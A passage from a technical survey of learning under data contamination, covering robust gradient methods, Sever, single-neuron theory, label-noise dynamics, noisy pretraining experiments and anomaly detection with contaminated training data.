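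The constant 2.5 is harder to justify for real data. The noise in the simulations had a standard deviation of 1, and noise twice as large would require twice the threshold. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the constant by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out data. But if 80% of the tasks are outliers, the average held-out error mostly reflects them, and the user doesn't know which tasks to leave out.

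When in doubt, a lower threshold is safer. Each unnecessary direction adds one coefficient to estimate, which raises a task's expected squared error by about 1/n, or 0.007 with 150 patients. Losing a true direction omits a coefficient whose square averages 1.33 in the simulations, about 200 times as much. More patients would reduce only the error from unnecessary directions. This is why the theorem measures only how much of the true subspace is missing, and why keeping 20 directions when r = 10 does little harm.

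### What a deep encoder lacks

The linear problem has one correct subspace, and each subspace has exactly one projection matrix, so the error of an estimate is a well-defined angle or distance. Deep encoders have no such agreed measure of error.

In the linear problem, the noise in the spectrum also has a predictable size, so a threshold can separate it from the signal. This works because step 1 fits each task separately, so a bad hospital can't affect another hospital's estimate. But a hospital with 150 patients has far too little data to train a deep network from scratch, so the tasks have to share an encoder from the start. This lets the outlier tasks shape the features that the clean tasks use. Some defences against poisoning examine the singular directions of a network's features, but only after the outliers have influenced those features.

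A computer can solve least squares and compute the singular value decomposition exactly, up to rounding. The sum of unsquared distances is not convex, but Lerman and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the data, their algorithm for minimizing it reaches the true subspace from any starting point. They also use the algorithm to train neural networks in fewer dimensions, but the proof covers only the search for the subspace.

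The theorems can still apply to linear models on top of a fixed encoder that was trained elsewhere. If the encoder's representations have 1,000 coordinates, these replace the 80 measurements, and each task needs at least several thousand samples of its own.

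## Theorems for models trained by gradient descent

Each step of gradient descent follows an average of the samples' gradients, so replacing that average with a robust estimate of the mean can protect training from outliers. The resulting guarantees are strong for linear models and weaken as the model becomes more like a deep network.

### A robust mean at every step

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, change only one line of gradient descent:

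```
Input: data, contamination ratio ε, step size η, number of steps T
1. Split the data into T batches and choose starting parameters θ.
2. For each batch:
   a. Compute the gradient of every sample's loss at θ.
   b. Let g be a robust mean of these gradients.
   c. Replace θ by θ − ηg.
3. Return θ.
```

For Huber contamination, they compute the robust mean with the halving method of Lai and colleagues, which requires knowing ε in this setting. They use a fresh batch for each step only to simplify the proof.

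The proof assumes that the expected loss on clean data is convex, with curvature between two positive limits in every direction. Suppose these limits are 1 and 3, the step size is 0.5, and D is the distance to the best parameters θ*. A step using the exact gradient at least halves D. If the robust mean differs from the exact gradient by at most 0.4D + b, this error adds at most 0.2D + 0.5b, so the new distance is at most 0.7D + 0.5b. After 20 steps from D = 10, the starting distance contributes at most about 0.008 to this bound, and the b terms contribute at most about 1.7b.

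The error of the gradient estimate depends on D because gradients vary more across samples when the fit is bad. In linear regression with noise z, a sample's gradient is xxᵀ(θ − θ*) − xz. The first term dominates far from θ*, so the spread of the gradients grows with the distance from θ*, and the error of the robust mean is proportional to √ε times that spread. If ε is too large, this error can exceed the true gradient, which would move θ towards θ*. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, the method then stayed at its starting point.

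Near θ*, only the noise contributes to the spread of the gradients. With unlimited data and p parameters, the final error is therefore of order σ√(ε log p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, regardless of the length of θ*. If one instead estimates the average of xy robustly in a single step and computes θ from that, the error bound grows with the length of θ*. For σ = 1 and a θ* of length 10, the one-step bound is about 14 times as large as the bound for gradient descent.

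In simulated regressions with ε = 0.1, the outliers had very large inputs and a response of 0. The error of robust gradient descent didn't grow with the dimension, unlike that of ordinary least squares, the Huber loss and three other methods. In a classification test, the outliers had flipped labels and enlarged inputs, and ordinary logistic regression got nearly every clean test label wrong. In a test on photographs of faces, the pixels were the samples, and blocks covered up to 28% of them. Robust gradient descent had a reconstruction error of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best reconstruction possible with the same linear model.

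When ε is unknown, Prasad and colleagues run the method with several values of ε and hold a tournament between the fitted models. For each pair, they measure the share of held-out data that falls in the region where the first model gives a higher density than the second. The model that predicted this share more accurately wins. In simulations, the winner was about as accurate as the model fitted with the true ε.

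### Sever

Computing a robust mean costs more than an ordinary gradient step, and most of these computations remove nothing. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, therefore train the model first and look for outliers afterwards:

```
Input: samples, a training procedure, a bound σ on the gradients' spread
1. Train on the remaining samples until the average gradient is near 0.
2. Compute each remaining sample's gradient and subtract the average.
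3. Find the direction v in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared gradient component along v.
5. If the average score is at most a constant times σ², return the model.
6. Otherwise draw a random threshold between 0 and the highest score,
   remove all samples that reach it, and go back to step 1.
```

Steps 2 to 6 run the filter for bounded-variance distributions on the gradients. They work because training has made the average gradient over all the samples in use zero. If the model is still wrong for the clean samples, their average gradient has length g, and the outliers must cancel it. As in mean estimation, outliers that shift an average by g add about g²/ε to the variance in that direction. If no direction has variance above order σ², g is at most of order σ√ε.

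The theorem allows strong contamination. It assumes that at every setting of the parameters, the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in each direction and their average is within σ√ε of its expected value. With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns a point where the expected clean loss has a gradient of order σ√ε, plus any error left by the training procedure. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this bound, and the loss needn't be convex. If it is convex and the parameters lie within a distance r of the origin, the loss is within order rσ√ε of the minimum, again apart from the training error.

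The algorithm takes σ as an input instead of ε. In the experiments, however, Diakonikolas and colleagues removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring samples in each of a few rounds and calculated this share from the true ε.

Sever was tested on spam detection with a linear classifier trained on 4,137 emails with 5,116 features, plus outliers from a strong poisoning algorithm. With outliers equal to 1% of the clean data, the worst attack on Sever raised its test error from 3% to 7.3%. The other defences, such as removing samples with a large loss or a long gradient, had worst test errors between 13.4% and 20.5%. Gradient length, like distance from the mean, is a poor criterion for identifying outliers in thousands of dimensions.

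At 3%, six of 48 attacks still raised Sever's error substantially, in the worst case to 13.5%. Some outliers went undetected in the first round because the classifier labelled them as the attacker wanted, which made their gradients zero. They could be detected only after removing other outliers had changed the classifier. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% for all six attacks. The researchers could see that two rounds were too few because they had clean test data, which a user may lack.

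The regression task was to predict protein activity from 410 features, with 3,084 training samples. The researchers designed outliers whose gradients cancel those of the clean samples when all coefficients are zero, so that the fitted model predicts zero for everything. With 10% outliers, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 without outliers and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. Most of those did worse than no defence because they mainly removed good samples. With very few planted outliers, every method beat the result on the original data, apparently by removing outliers already there.

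These results are better than the theory predicts. For linear regression in d dimensions, the theorem requires on the order of d⁵/ε² samples, which is about 10¹⁵ here, ignoring constants.

### A network with a billion parameters

For general losses, the conditions of Sever's theorem hold with high probability once the sample size is of order

dL²/(σ²ε),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here d is the number of parameters, and L limits how far a single sample's gradient can be from the average. With d = 10⁹ and ε = 0.01, this is 10¹¹ samples if L² is about σ², which is the case only when the gradients vary along very few directions. If they vary equally in all directions, L² is of order dσ² and the requirement rises to 10²⁰. By comparison, ten trillion words of text, cut into passages of 1,000 words, give only 10¹⁰ samples. For the method of Prasad and colleagues, the sample size must be well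 above εd², or 10¹⁶. Computation is also a problem. At four bytes per number, the gradients of a million samples would fill four petabytes, unless the program recomputes them whenever it needs them.

Such bounds are often pessimistic, but Sever can fail completely on a large network. If the network fits all its training samples, including the outliers, every sample's gradient is close to zero. The gradients then have no direction of large variance, so Sever returns the network unchanged. The theorem's conditions don't hold in this case, because the average gradient on the clean training samples is near zero while the expected gradient on new clean data may be large.

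Even when the guarantee holds, it only ensures a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is small. For example, a network might multiply its input by a matrix W, apply the ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and combine the results with weights a. If W and a are both zero, changing either alone has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero for any dataset. This point satisfies the guarantee, but the encoder returns zero for every image. Li, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* that convergence to a stationary point isn't enough to learn even one ReLU neuron.

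Diakonikolas and colleagues identify how to learn a representation robustly as an open problem. They suggest learning it from a dataset known to be free of outliers and hoping that it remains useful on contaminated data from the same field.

### One neuron with adversarial labels

To prove more than convergence to a stationary point, theorists have studied the smallest nonlinear case, the single-index model. It predicts y by f(w·x), where w is a hidden direction and f is a function of one variable, called the link or activation function. A single neuron has this form. It represents x by the single number w·x, so the angle between the learned and true directions measures the error, and no separate definition of a good encoder is needed.

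Suppose the inputs x follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, and an adversary may choose the labels. Let OPT be the smallest expected squared error that any allowed w can achieve on the corrupted data. The usual guarantee is an error of at most C·OPT plus a term that shrinks with more data, where the constant C doesn't depend on d. The learner doesn't need to be given OPT or ε.

OPT depends on both the share of corrupted labels and the size of their errors. If 1% of the labels are off by 1 and the rest are exact, OPT is at most 0.01. If they are off by 100, OPT can be as large as 100. At that value, for a link function whose average square is 1, every direction w satisfies the bound with C = 3, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any direction. Unlike the error of the median, this error bound can grow without limit as the outliers become more extreme, even when ε is small.

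Accepting the factor C makes a fast algorithm possible. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Robust Learning of Gaussian Single-Index Models*, cite strong evidence that reaching an error of OPT plus a small number s requires a running time of d raised to a power that grows polynomially in 1/s, even for a ReLU neuron.

### The information exponent

How hard it is to find w depends on the link function f. Any reasonable f is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when z is standard normal. Apart from scaling, the first few after the constant are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. The information exponent k* is the lowest degree of a nonconstant Hermite polynomial with a nonzero weight in f. It is 1 for the ReLU function, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z.

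Let m be the cosine of the angle between a guess and the true direction. The k-th Hermite polynomials of the projections onto these two directions have a correlation of mᵏ. In 10,000 dimensions, m is typically about 0.01 for a random guess, so the first useful signal is about 0.01 for k* = 1 but 0.000001 for k* = 3. An adversary who controls the labels can easily mask the weaker signal.

Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore compute a good starting point before using gradient descent. For k* = 2, they average y(xxᵀ − I) over the data, where I is the identity matrix. With clean labels and unlimited data, this average is a multiple of wwᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue belongs to the true direction w. Because the inputs are still normally distributed, corrupted labels can change the average along any direction by at most order √OPT. If OPT is small enough, the leading eigenvector stays close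 to w. For larger k*, they do the same with products of more coordinates, arranged as a matrix. Gradient descent from this starting point then reaches an error of order OPT.

The method uses on the order of d^⌈k*/2⌉ + d/s samples, up to logarithmic factors, for an additional error of s. In 10,000 dimensions, the first term is 10⁴ for k* = 1 or 2 and 10⁸ for k* = 3 or 4. The method requires a known link function and a fixed k*.

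### When the activation function is unknown

Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models*, drop the requirement that f is known. They assume only that f never decreases and isn't too steep, and a more general version of their theorem allows jumps.

Ordinary gradient descent can fail here even if f is known, because the gradient of the squared error may point away from the true direction for some increasing functions. Earlier work solved this by smoothing f. But the gradient also contains the derivative of f, which must be estimated from corrupted labels when f is unknown. A fitted function can be close to f everywhere while its derivative is far off, as when a staircase approximates a ramp. The researchers saw no way to show that alternating between fitting f and updating w overcomes this problem.

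Their method finds a useful direction without estimating f. It groups samples for which w·x, computed with the current guess w, has nearly the same value. If the guess were right and the labels clean, the rest of x would be unrelated to y within each group. If the guess is wrong, y tends to be higher for samples that lie further towards the true direction. The average of y times the part of x perpendicular to w therefore points towards the part of the true direction that w is missing. The method combines the groups' averages in a matrix and uses its leading eigenvectors to update w.

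This gives an error of order OPT in polynomial time, with a constant that is the same for every dimension and every such f. The number of samples needed grows as d². The guarantee depends heavily on the inputs being normally distributed, because the proof needs the part of x perpendicular to w to be independent of w·x.

### Corrupted inputs

In all these results for one neuron, the adversary controls the labels but not the inputs. Li and colleagues also allow the distribution of inputs to shift, but only by reweighting the inputs already in it, which cannot introduce a new kind of input.

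*Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (Das, Chatterjee and Batra, 2026) allows strong contamination of both inputs and responses. The clean responses are f(w·x) plus noise that has variance σ² and may have heavy tails. The link function f is known and smooth. The paper's conditions cover the logistic function and tanh. They also cover GELU and Swish, activation functions that first fall and then rise and are common in language models. They don't cover ReLU, which has a kink.

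The first stage estimates the direction in which the vectors yx are longest on average. For f(z) = z² without noise, the average square of yx is 15 along the true direction and 3 along any perpendicular one. A robust version of principal component analysis finds the true direction up to its sign, with an error of order ε^(1/4). The second stage is robust gradient descent from Prasad and colleagues. It works because the expected loss is convex within a certain distance of the true direction, and this distance doesn't shrink as d grows. The final error is of order σ√ε. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.0001 and σ = 1 the first stage gives an error of 0.1 and the second reduces it to 0.01.

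The number of samples required grows linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors. The tolerated ε is also independent of d, but it is tiny. For f(z) = z², Das and colleagues' formula guarantees convexity only within a distance of about 0.03. The first stage must produce an estimate inside this region, so ε must be at most of order 0.03⁴, or about one in a million, and other factors in their condition lower this limit further. Both stages also need ε as an input.

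Barik, Krishna and Tan (2024), in *A Sample Efficient Alternating Minimization-Based Algorithm for Robust Phase Retrieval*, prove a weaker result for f(z) = z² that shows how much corrupted inputs add to the difficulty. In their setting, the adversary can change only the responses, and the learner is given the number of outliers. Their method alternates between fitting the model and keeping the samples with the smallest errors. Its guarantee holds only if ε goes to zero as the sample grows.

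### Early stopping in very wide networks

Most theorems about whole networks allow contamination only in the labels. One group covers networks so wide that training hardly moves any single weight. In this regime, called lazy training, the network's output depends almost linearly on the small changes in its weights, and its features remain those of its random initialization. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) analysed label noise in this regime.

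A simplified example explains why stopping early can help. Suppose the training set contains 100 nearly identical photographs whose correct label is 1, but 20 of them are labelled −1. In lazy training, a step that fits one photograph changes the output for another in proportion to their similarity. Let this similarity be 0.99 between any two of the photographs and 1 between a photograph and itself. Changes shared by all 100 photographs then proceed at a rate of 1 + 99 × 0.99 ≈ 99, while differences between them develop at a rate of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network quickly learns the average label of 0.6, which has the right sign for every photograph. Fitting the 20 wrong labels takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

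Stopping training in between gives the right answer without knowing ε. The wrong labels may be adversarial, as long as most labels in each group are correct. But if there are ten groups of equal size, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can mislabel an entire group, and early stopping doesn't prevent the resulting error.

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) studied adversarial label noise in the early phase of stochastic gradient descent. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that a linear classifier largely explains how networks behave in that phase. Therefore, neither approach describes how contamination affects features that change substantially during training.

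### Learning the signal, then memorising the noise

Han and colleagues analyse a network that does learn features. Each input has two patches of d numbers each. One patch is the signal, a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other. The other is random normal noise, different for every sample and unrelated to the class. Labels flip at random with a fixed probability below one half, which may differ between the classes. The network has two layers. The first applies the same filters to both patches, followed by the ReLU function, and the second averages the results with fixed weights.

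Gradient descent changes a filter only by adding multiples of μ and of the samples' noise patches. Two kinds of coefficients therefore describe the filter's state. γ measures how much signal it has learned, and ρᵢ measures how far it has memorised the noise in sample i. The network's score for sample i's given label is roughly γ + ρᵢ if the label is right and ρᵢ − γ if it is wrong.

At first γ grows faster than ρᵢ, because every correctly labelled sample increases γ, while only sample i contributes to ρᵢ. The paper's simulation uses 100 samples, with d = 2,000, a μ of length 20, noise of variance 1 and 10% of the labels flipped. With these values, the paper's update rule initially makes γ grow about eight times as fast as ρᵢ. At the end of this first stage, the network assigns every training sample to its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

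The balance then changes because the logistic loss gives little weight to samples the network already fits. When γ is 3 and the ρᵢ are still small, a correctly labelled sample has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled one 0.95. The mislabelled samples dominate the gradient, and their ρᵢ grow until many of them exceed γ. By the time the training loss is close to zero, the network has memorised a constant share of the wrong labels.

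At the end of the first stage, the theorem bounds the test error above by exp(−d/(C′n)), where n is the number of samples and C′ is a constant. This bound is tiny because the theorem requires d to be well above n². After the second stage, the test error is at least half the smaller flip probability, or 5% if both are 10%. This lower bound depends on an unusual test set, in which each noise patch is a training sample's noise patch plus fresh noise, so a memorised pattern can recur with the other class. In real data, a background that appears in many photographs might have this effect. With entirely new noise, memorised patterns would match the test inputs only weakly, and the theorem doesn't show that memorising them does harm in that case.

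The analysis also supports the common practice of cleaning data with a loss threshold. At the end of the first stage, every correctly labelled sample has a loss of at most log 2, about 0.69, and every mislabelled one has a loss of at least log 2. This threshold doesn't depend on ε, but the right time to apply it depends on quantities that nobody can compute for real data, so Han and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out data peaks. The held-out labels may be noisy too. If they flip with probability 0.2 in both classes, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 74% and one of 80% as 68%, so the peak stays in the same place, though adversarial labels could move it.

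The same two stages appeared when the researchers trained a deeper image network on two classes of small photographs with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the mislabelled samples first fell and later rose to 100%. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because with 10,000 training images it requires the input dimension d to exceed 100 million, and each image has only 3,072 numbers.

### Outliers in the inputs of a network

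The table compares the assumptions of these results:

| Result | Model | What may be corrupted | Is ε an input? | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust gradient descent | Linear and logistic regression, among others | Inputs and labels | Yes | Error of the parameters |
| Sever | Any model whose clean gradients meet its conditions | Inputs and labels | No, but σ is | Size of the gradient |
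| One neuron, 2024 and 2025 | f(w·x) with normal inputs | Labels | No | Squared error, relative to OPT |
| One neuron, 2026 | f(w·x) with normal inputs and known f | Inputs and labels | Yes | Error of the direction |
| Two-stage analysis | Two-layer network with a fixed second layer | Labels, at random | No | Test error at two moments in training |

Of these theorems, only Sever's is stated broadly enough to cover arbitrary outliers in a deep encoder, and it bounds the gradient rather than the quality of the representation. The two-stage analysis follows a network's features, but its argument fails if outliers can share a pattern in their inputs. In its model, a pattern's coefficient grows roughly in proportion to the share of samples that contain it times its squared length. Noise that differs in every sample has a share of only 1/n. But if 1% of the samples contain the same planted pattern,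 ten times as long as μ, the network learns it about as fast as the signal, so stopping early would not keep it out.

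## Controlled experiments on networks trained with noisy data

Two recent experiments added random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the training text of language models, with different results. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters at contamination ratios of 1%, 5% and 20%. At 20%, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and found that random tokens can make training fail. With 5% noise, training failed in 15% of the runs of a 35-layer model.

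### Why random text can be nearly harmless

Ru and colleagues drew their noise from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. They made about 100 tokens more frequent than the rest because some tokens also recur often in garbled web text. At ε = 0.05, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. Part of this increase arose because noise replaced some of the clean text in a fixed number of training steps. The gap between models trained with and without noise was smaller when both had trained on the same amount of clean text.

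To explain the result, they treat the dataset as a Huber mixture and assume that clean text and noise have disjoint supports. This means that no context, the text before the token to be predicted, can occur in both. The loss then splits into two parts:

L(mixture) = (1 − ε) · L(clean) + ε · L(noise).

Because the two parts involve different contexts, a completely flexible network could minimise both at once, and the noise would do no harm at any ε below 1. A real network has limited capacity, so learning the noise may worsen its predictions on clean text.

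Ru and colleagues describe this trade-off with an exchange rate k. Let p_c be the typical probability that a model trained on clean data gives to the correct next token in clean text, and p_n the same for noise. Suppose that learning the noise lowers p_c by t and raises p_n by t/k. They prove that this can't reduce the loss on the mixture if

ε ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n).

For example, let p_c = 0.05, p_n = 1/60,000 and k = 1,000, which gives a threshold of 25%. Lowering p_c by 0.001 raises the clean loss by about 0.02 and reduces the noise loss by about 0.06. At ε = 0.2, the weighted clean loss rises by 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and the weighted noise loss falls by only 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012, so the best model does not fit the noise. There is little to learn from uniform noise, since no model can predict it with a typical probability above about 1/50,000.

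The argument takes k as given and concerns only the model with the lowest loss. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds this model or that training remains stable. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse the training dynamics.

They did test one prediction of their argument, that noise concentrated on a narrow band of the vocabulary should harm the clean loss less than uniform noise because it is easier to predict. At ε = 0.05, it did. But linear classifiers trained on the resulting representations averaged 69.8% accuracy on four text classification tasks, compared with 71.2% for the model without noise and 71.3% for the model with 20% uniform noise. The difference disappeared when a small neural network replaced the linear classifier. A lower loss therefore doesn't guarantee a representation that is more useful to a linear classifier.

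### Noise that makes training diverge

Zhang and colleagues counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. They ran each setting with 20 random seeds, because runs that differ only in the seed can end very differently. Without added noise, no run diverged at any model size.

The first experiments tested which noise is most harmful, using a model with 540 million parameters and ε = 0.55. Noise drawn from a small set of tokens caused more divergence than noise drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000. When the noise used only five distinct tokens, it hardly mattered whether these were very common in the clean text or never appeared there. Inserting noise between the words of a document was more harmful than overwriting words with it.

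They then varied the size of the model, using the most harmful combination, five tokens inserted into documents. Widening a 10-layer model from 540 million to 3.4 billion parameters had a limited effect on how often it diverged, while adding layers had a much larger effect. The 35-layer model that diverged at 5% noise had 2.5 billion parameters, fewer than the widest 10-layer model.

The 15% figure comes from three runs out of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 3% to 38%, and the difference between three failures and none on clean data could still be due to chance. The evidence for an effect is stronger than this one setting suggests, because the divergence rate also rose consistently with ε and with model size.

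The failures involved the attention layers, which score pairs of tokens and turn the scores into weights. When one score is far above the others, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training becomes unstable. In settings where some runs diverged because of noise, the largest score after 1,000 steps was above about 1,800. When a high learning rate caused the divergence, it was above about 4,000. An engineer can use this difference to tell whether the data or the learning rate is the more likely cause.

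QK-layernorm, a simple remedy that rescales the query and key vectors before the model compares them to compute attention scores, prevented every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even at 70% noise, where all runs had diverged without it. Cleaning the data was still better, because noise raised the loss on clean tokens even in stable runs.

### How the two results fit together

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

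| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, most harmful setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noise tokens | Whole vocabulary | Five tokens |
| Position of the noise | Added to the dataset as separate text | Inserted between the words of each document |
| Layers | 12 in the main model | 5 to 35 |
| Training length | About 200 billion tokens, with many repeats | About 5 billion tokens, without repeats |
| Runs per setting | 1 | 20 |
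| Main measurement | Loss on clean text | Share of runs that diverge |

Inserting noise into documents violates the assumption of disjoint supports. Either a real token or a noise token can then follow the same words, so even a perfect model must assign probability ε to noise. This raises its loss on each clean token by about −log(1 − ε), which is 0.05 at ε = 0.05 and 0.80 at ε = 0.55. Separate stretches of noise don't cause this increase, because a few tokens are enough to identify them as noise.

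The noise ratio at which training diverges depends on the training recipe as well as the data, unlike the breakdown point of the median. Zhang and colleagues trained without QK-layernorm. In their comparisons of model sizes, they used a learning-rate schedule designed for 15 trillion tokens but stopped after 20,000 steps, so the learning rate stayed close to its peak after the warm-up. Training with a different recipe might remain stable at the same noise ratio, as it did in the runs with QK-layernorm.

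Ru and colleagues could also have missed a rare failure. If 15% of runs diverge in some setting, a single run has an 85% chance of not diverging. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of noise with both training recipes, so it is uncertain how much each difference contributes. The evidence is strongest for the size of the noise vocabulary, because Zhang and colleagues varied it while keeping everything else fixed.

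### Random labels and the limit at one half

Networks can also learn from labels that are mostly wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added many randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image to the training data. With 100 such copies per image, a small convolutional network still classified 91% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. With 10 copies per image, a larger network reached 85% accuracy on the colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

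In the MNIST example, about 99% of the samples have a random label. Since there are ten digits, a tenth of these labels are right by chance. This means 11 of every 101 labels for an image are correct, while each wrong digit appears about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, so a network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will be right.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove the corresponding theorem in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*. If a network's estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow, it can approach the best possible accuracy without any special defence against the noise. This holds for K classes when the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones and the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes.

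This doesn't contradict the barrier at one half, which applies when the outliers can form a rival version of the clean data. Errors spread evenly over nine wrong classes can't do this. An adversary who controls slightly more than half of the labels could mark most cats as dogs, making "dog" the most common label for cats. With only two classes, all errors in a class fall on the same wrong label, and the theorem's limit is also one half.

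Learning from 89% wrong labels therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. In another test, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 noisy labels per clean one. With uniform noise, the correct digit has 14.3% of the labels and each wrong digit has 9.5%. They shifted the noise towards particular wrong digits and found that accuracy changed little until one of these was almost as common as the correct digit, when it fell. Starting from uniform noise, an adversary would have to shift only a few percent of the labels to reach that point.

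Networks also need more clean data when the noise is heavier. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues explain that the gradients from random labels largely cancel within a batch, leaving only a weak signal from the clean ones, so larger batches help. They also chose the best learning rate separately for each noise level, which someone with a noisy dataset may not be able to do as well.

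Irrelevant images did less harm than mislabelled ones. Adding photographs from a similar dataset, CIFAR-100, with random CIFAR-10 labels lowered accuracy about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. White noise with random labels had no appreciable effect, much like the shuffled pixels in Sasaki and Takenouchi's test.

### Learning the encoder without the labels

Wrong labels can damage an encoder only if the encoder learns from them. Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, first trained an encoder on the images alone, using the contrastive method SimCLR. They then added a classifier and trained the whole network on the noisy labels for 10 epochs (passes through the data). For comparison, they gave the same supervised training to a network with random starting weights and to one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The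 table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in percent:

| Share of wrong labels | Random start | ImageNet start | Self-supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

When 80% of the labels are wrong, self-supervised pretraining doubles accuracy compared with training from a random start, although it uses no additional images and no knowledge of ε. The encoder groups similar images before training on labels begins, so the network depends less on the labels to find useful features. In a longer test on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, the pretrained network also memorised the wrong labels more slowly.

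The gains were smaller with real annotation errors. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7%, a gain of 6 points, compared with almost 10 for random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-100 the gain was about 4 points instead of 9. People tend to confuse images that look alike, and an encoder that groups images by appearance can't correct these mistakes as easily as random ones. On Clothing-1M, which has a million images and labels from the web, about 40% of them wrong, the method outperformed both other starting points.

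Self-supervised pretraining also needs enough images. On a segmentation dataset of about 1,500 images, ImageNet pretraining worked much better, and combining the two worked best. Self-supervised pretraining does not protect against outliers among the images themselves.

### Anomaly detectors trained on contaminated data

Contaminated inputs are especially harmful to an anomaly detector, which learns what normal data look like and flags anything different. If the training data contain undetected attacks on a computer network, the detector may learn to treat such attacks as normal.

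Nkashama, Félicien and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, trained several detectors on normal network traffic mixed with known shares of attacks. The table gives their F1 scores, in percent, averaged over 20 runs. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct and the share of attacks that the detector finds. KDDCUP is an old dataset of simulated attacks, and IDS2018 is a more recent and more realistic one:

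| Detector | KDDCUP, ε = 0 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.12 | IDS2018, ε = 0 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM | 93.8 | 76.3 | 59.1 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 15.9 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8 | 82.7 | 71.4 | 69.9 | 60.2 | 23.4 |
| NeuTraL AD | 93.7 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 81.7 | 61.7 | 24.8 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| Autoencoder with a centre | 94.7 | 94.3 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 63.0 | 42.0 |

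An autoencoder compresses each input into a short representation and reconstructs the input from it. When used to detect outliers, it flags the inputs it reconstructs badly. DAGMM, which is built on an autoencoder, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the representations and reconstruction errors, without protection against outliers. Attacks in the training data can therefore shift the fitted distributions until legitimate traffic looks improbable. The sample mean has the same weakness, but in DAGMM the contamination also affects the network that computes the representations.

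Nkashama and colleagues developed the last detector in the table. They add a penalty of λ‖z − c‖² to the autoencoder's loss, where z is an input's representation and c is a learned centre. The penalty keeps the representations of normal traffic close together. On KDDCUP this almost removed the effect of 12% contamination, but on IDS2018 the score still fell by a third.

In KDDCUP the attacks mostly form groups distinct from normal traffic, while in IDS2018 many attacks look much like normal traffic and are harder to downweight. This agrees with the theory of the γ-divergence, which tolerates many outliers if they are far from the clean data but can fail if they are close. Real users may get lower scores than those in the table, because Nkashama and colleagues used labelled attacks to choose each detector's alarm threshold.

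One way to protect the encoder from contaminated data is to avoid training it on that data. Tsai and Peng (2023), in *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC*, use a fixed encoder to find outliers before training a detector. Their method repeatedly draws a few images at random and measures how similar every image in the dataset is to its closest match in the draw. Each image's score is its lowest similarity over all draws. Outliers get a low score when a draw contains only inliers, but inliers also get one if a draw contains only outliers.

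The method needs a clear majority of inliers. With 10 images per draw and ε = 0.1, about 35% of draws are entirely clean, and practically none consist only of outliers. At ε = 0.4, only 0.6% are clean, so 500 draws contain three clean ones on average, with a 5% chance that at least one draw consists entirely of outliers. Tsai and Peng report that removing the suspected outliers in this way improved all the detectors they tested.

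Xu, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection*, use networks with untrained random weights, so contamination can't affect the representations. They report good robustness, but the features also can't adapt to the data.

### Giving a detector the wrong ratio

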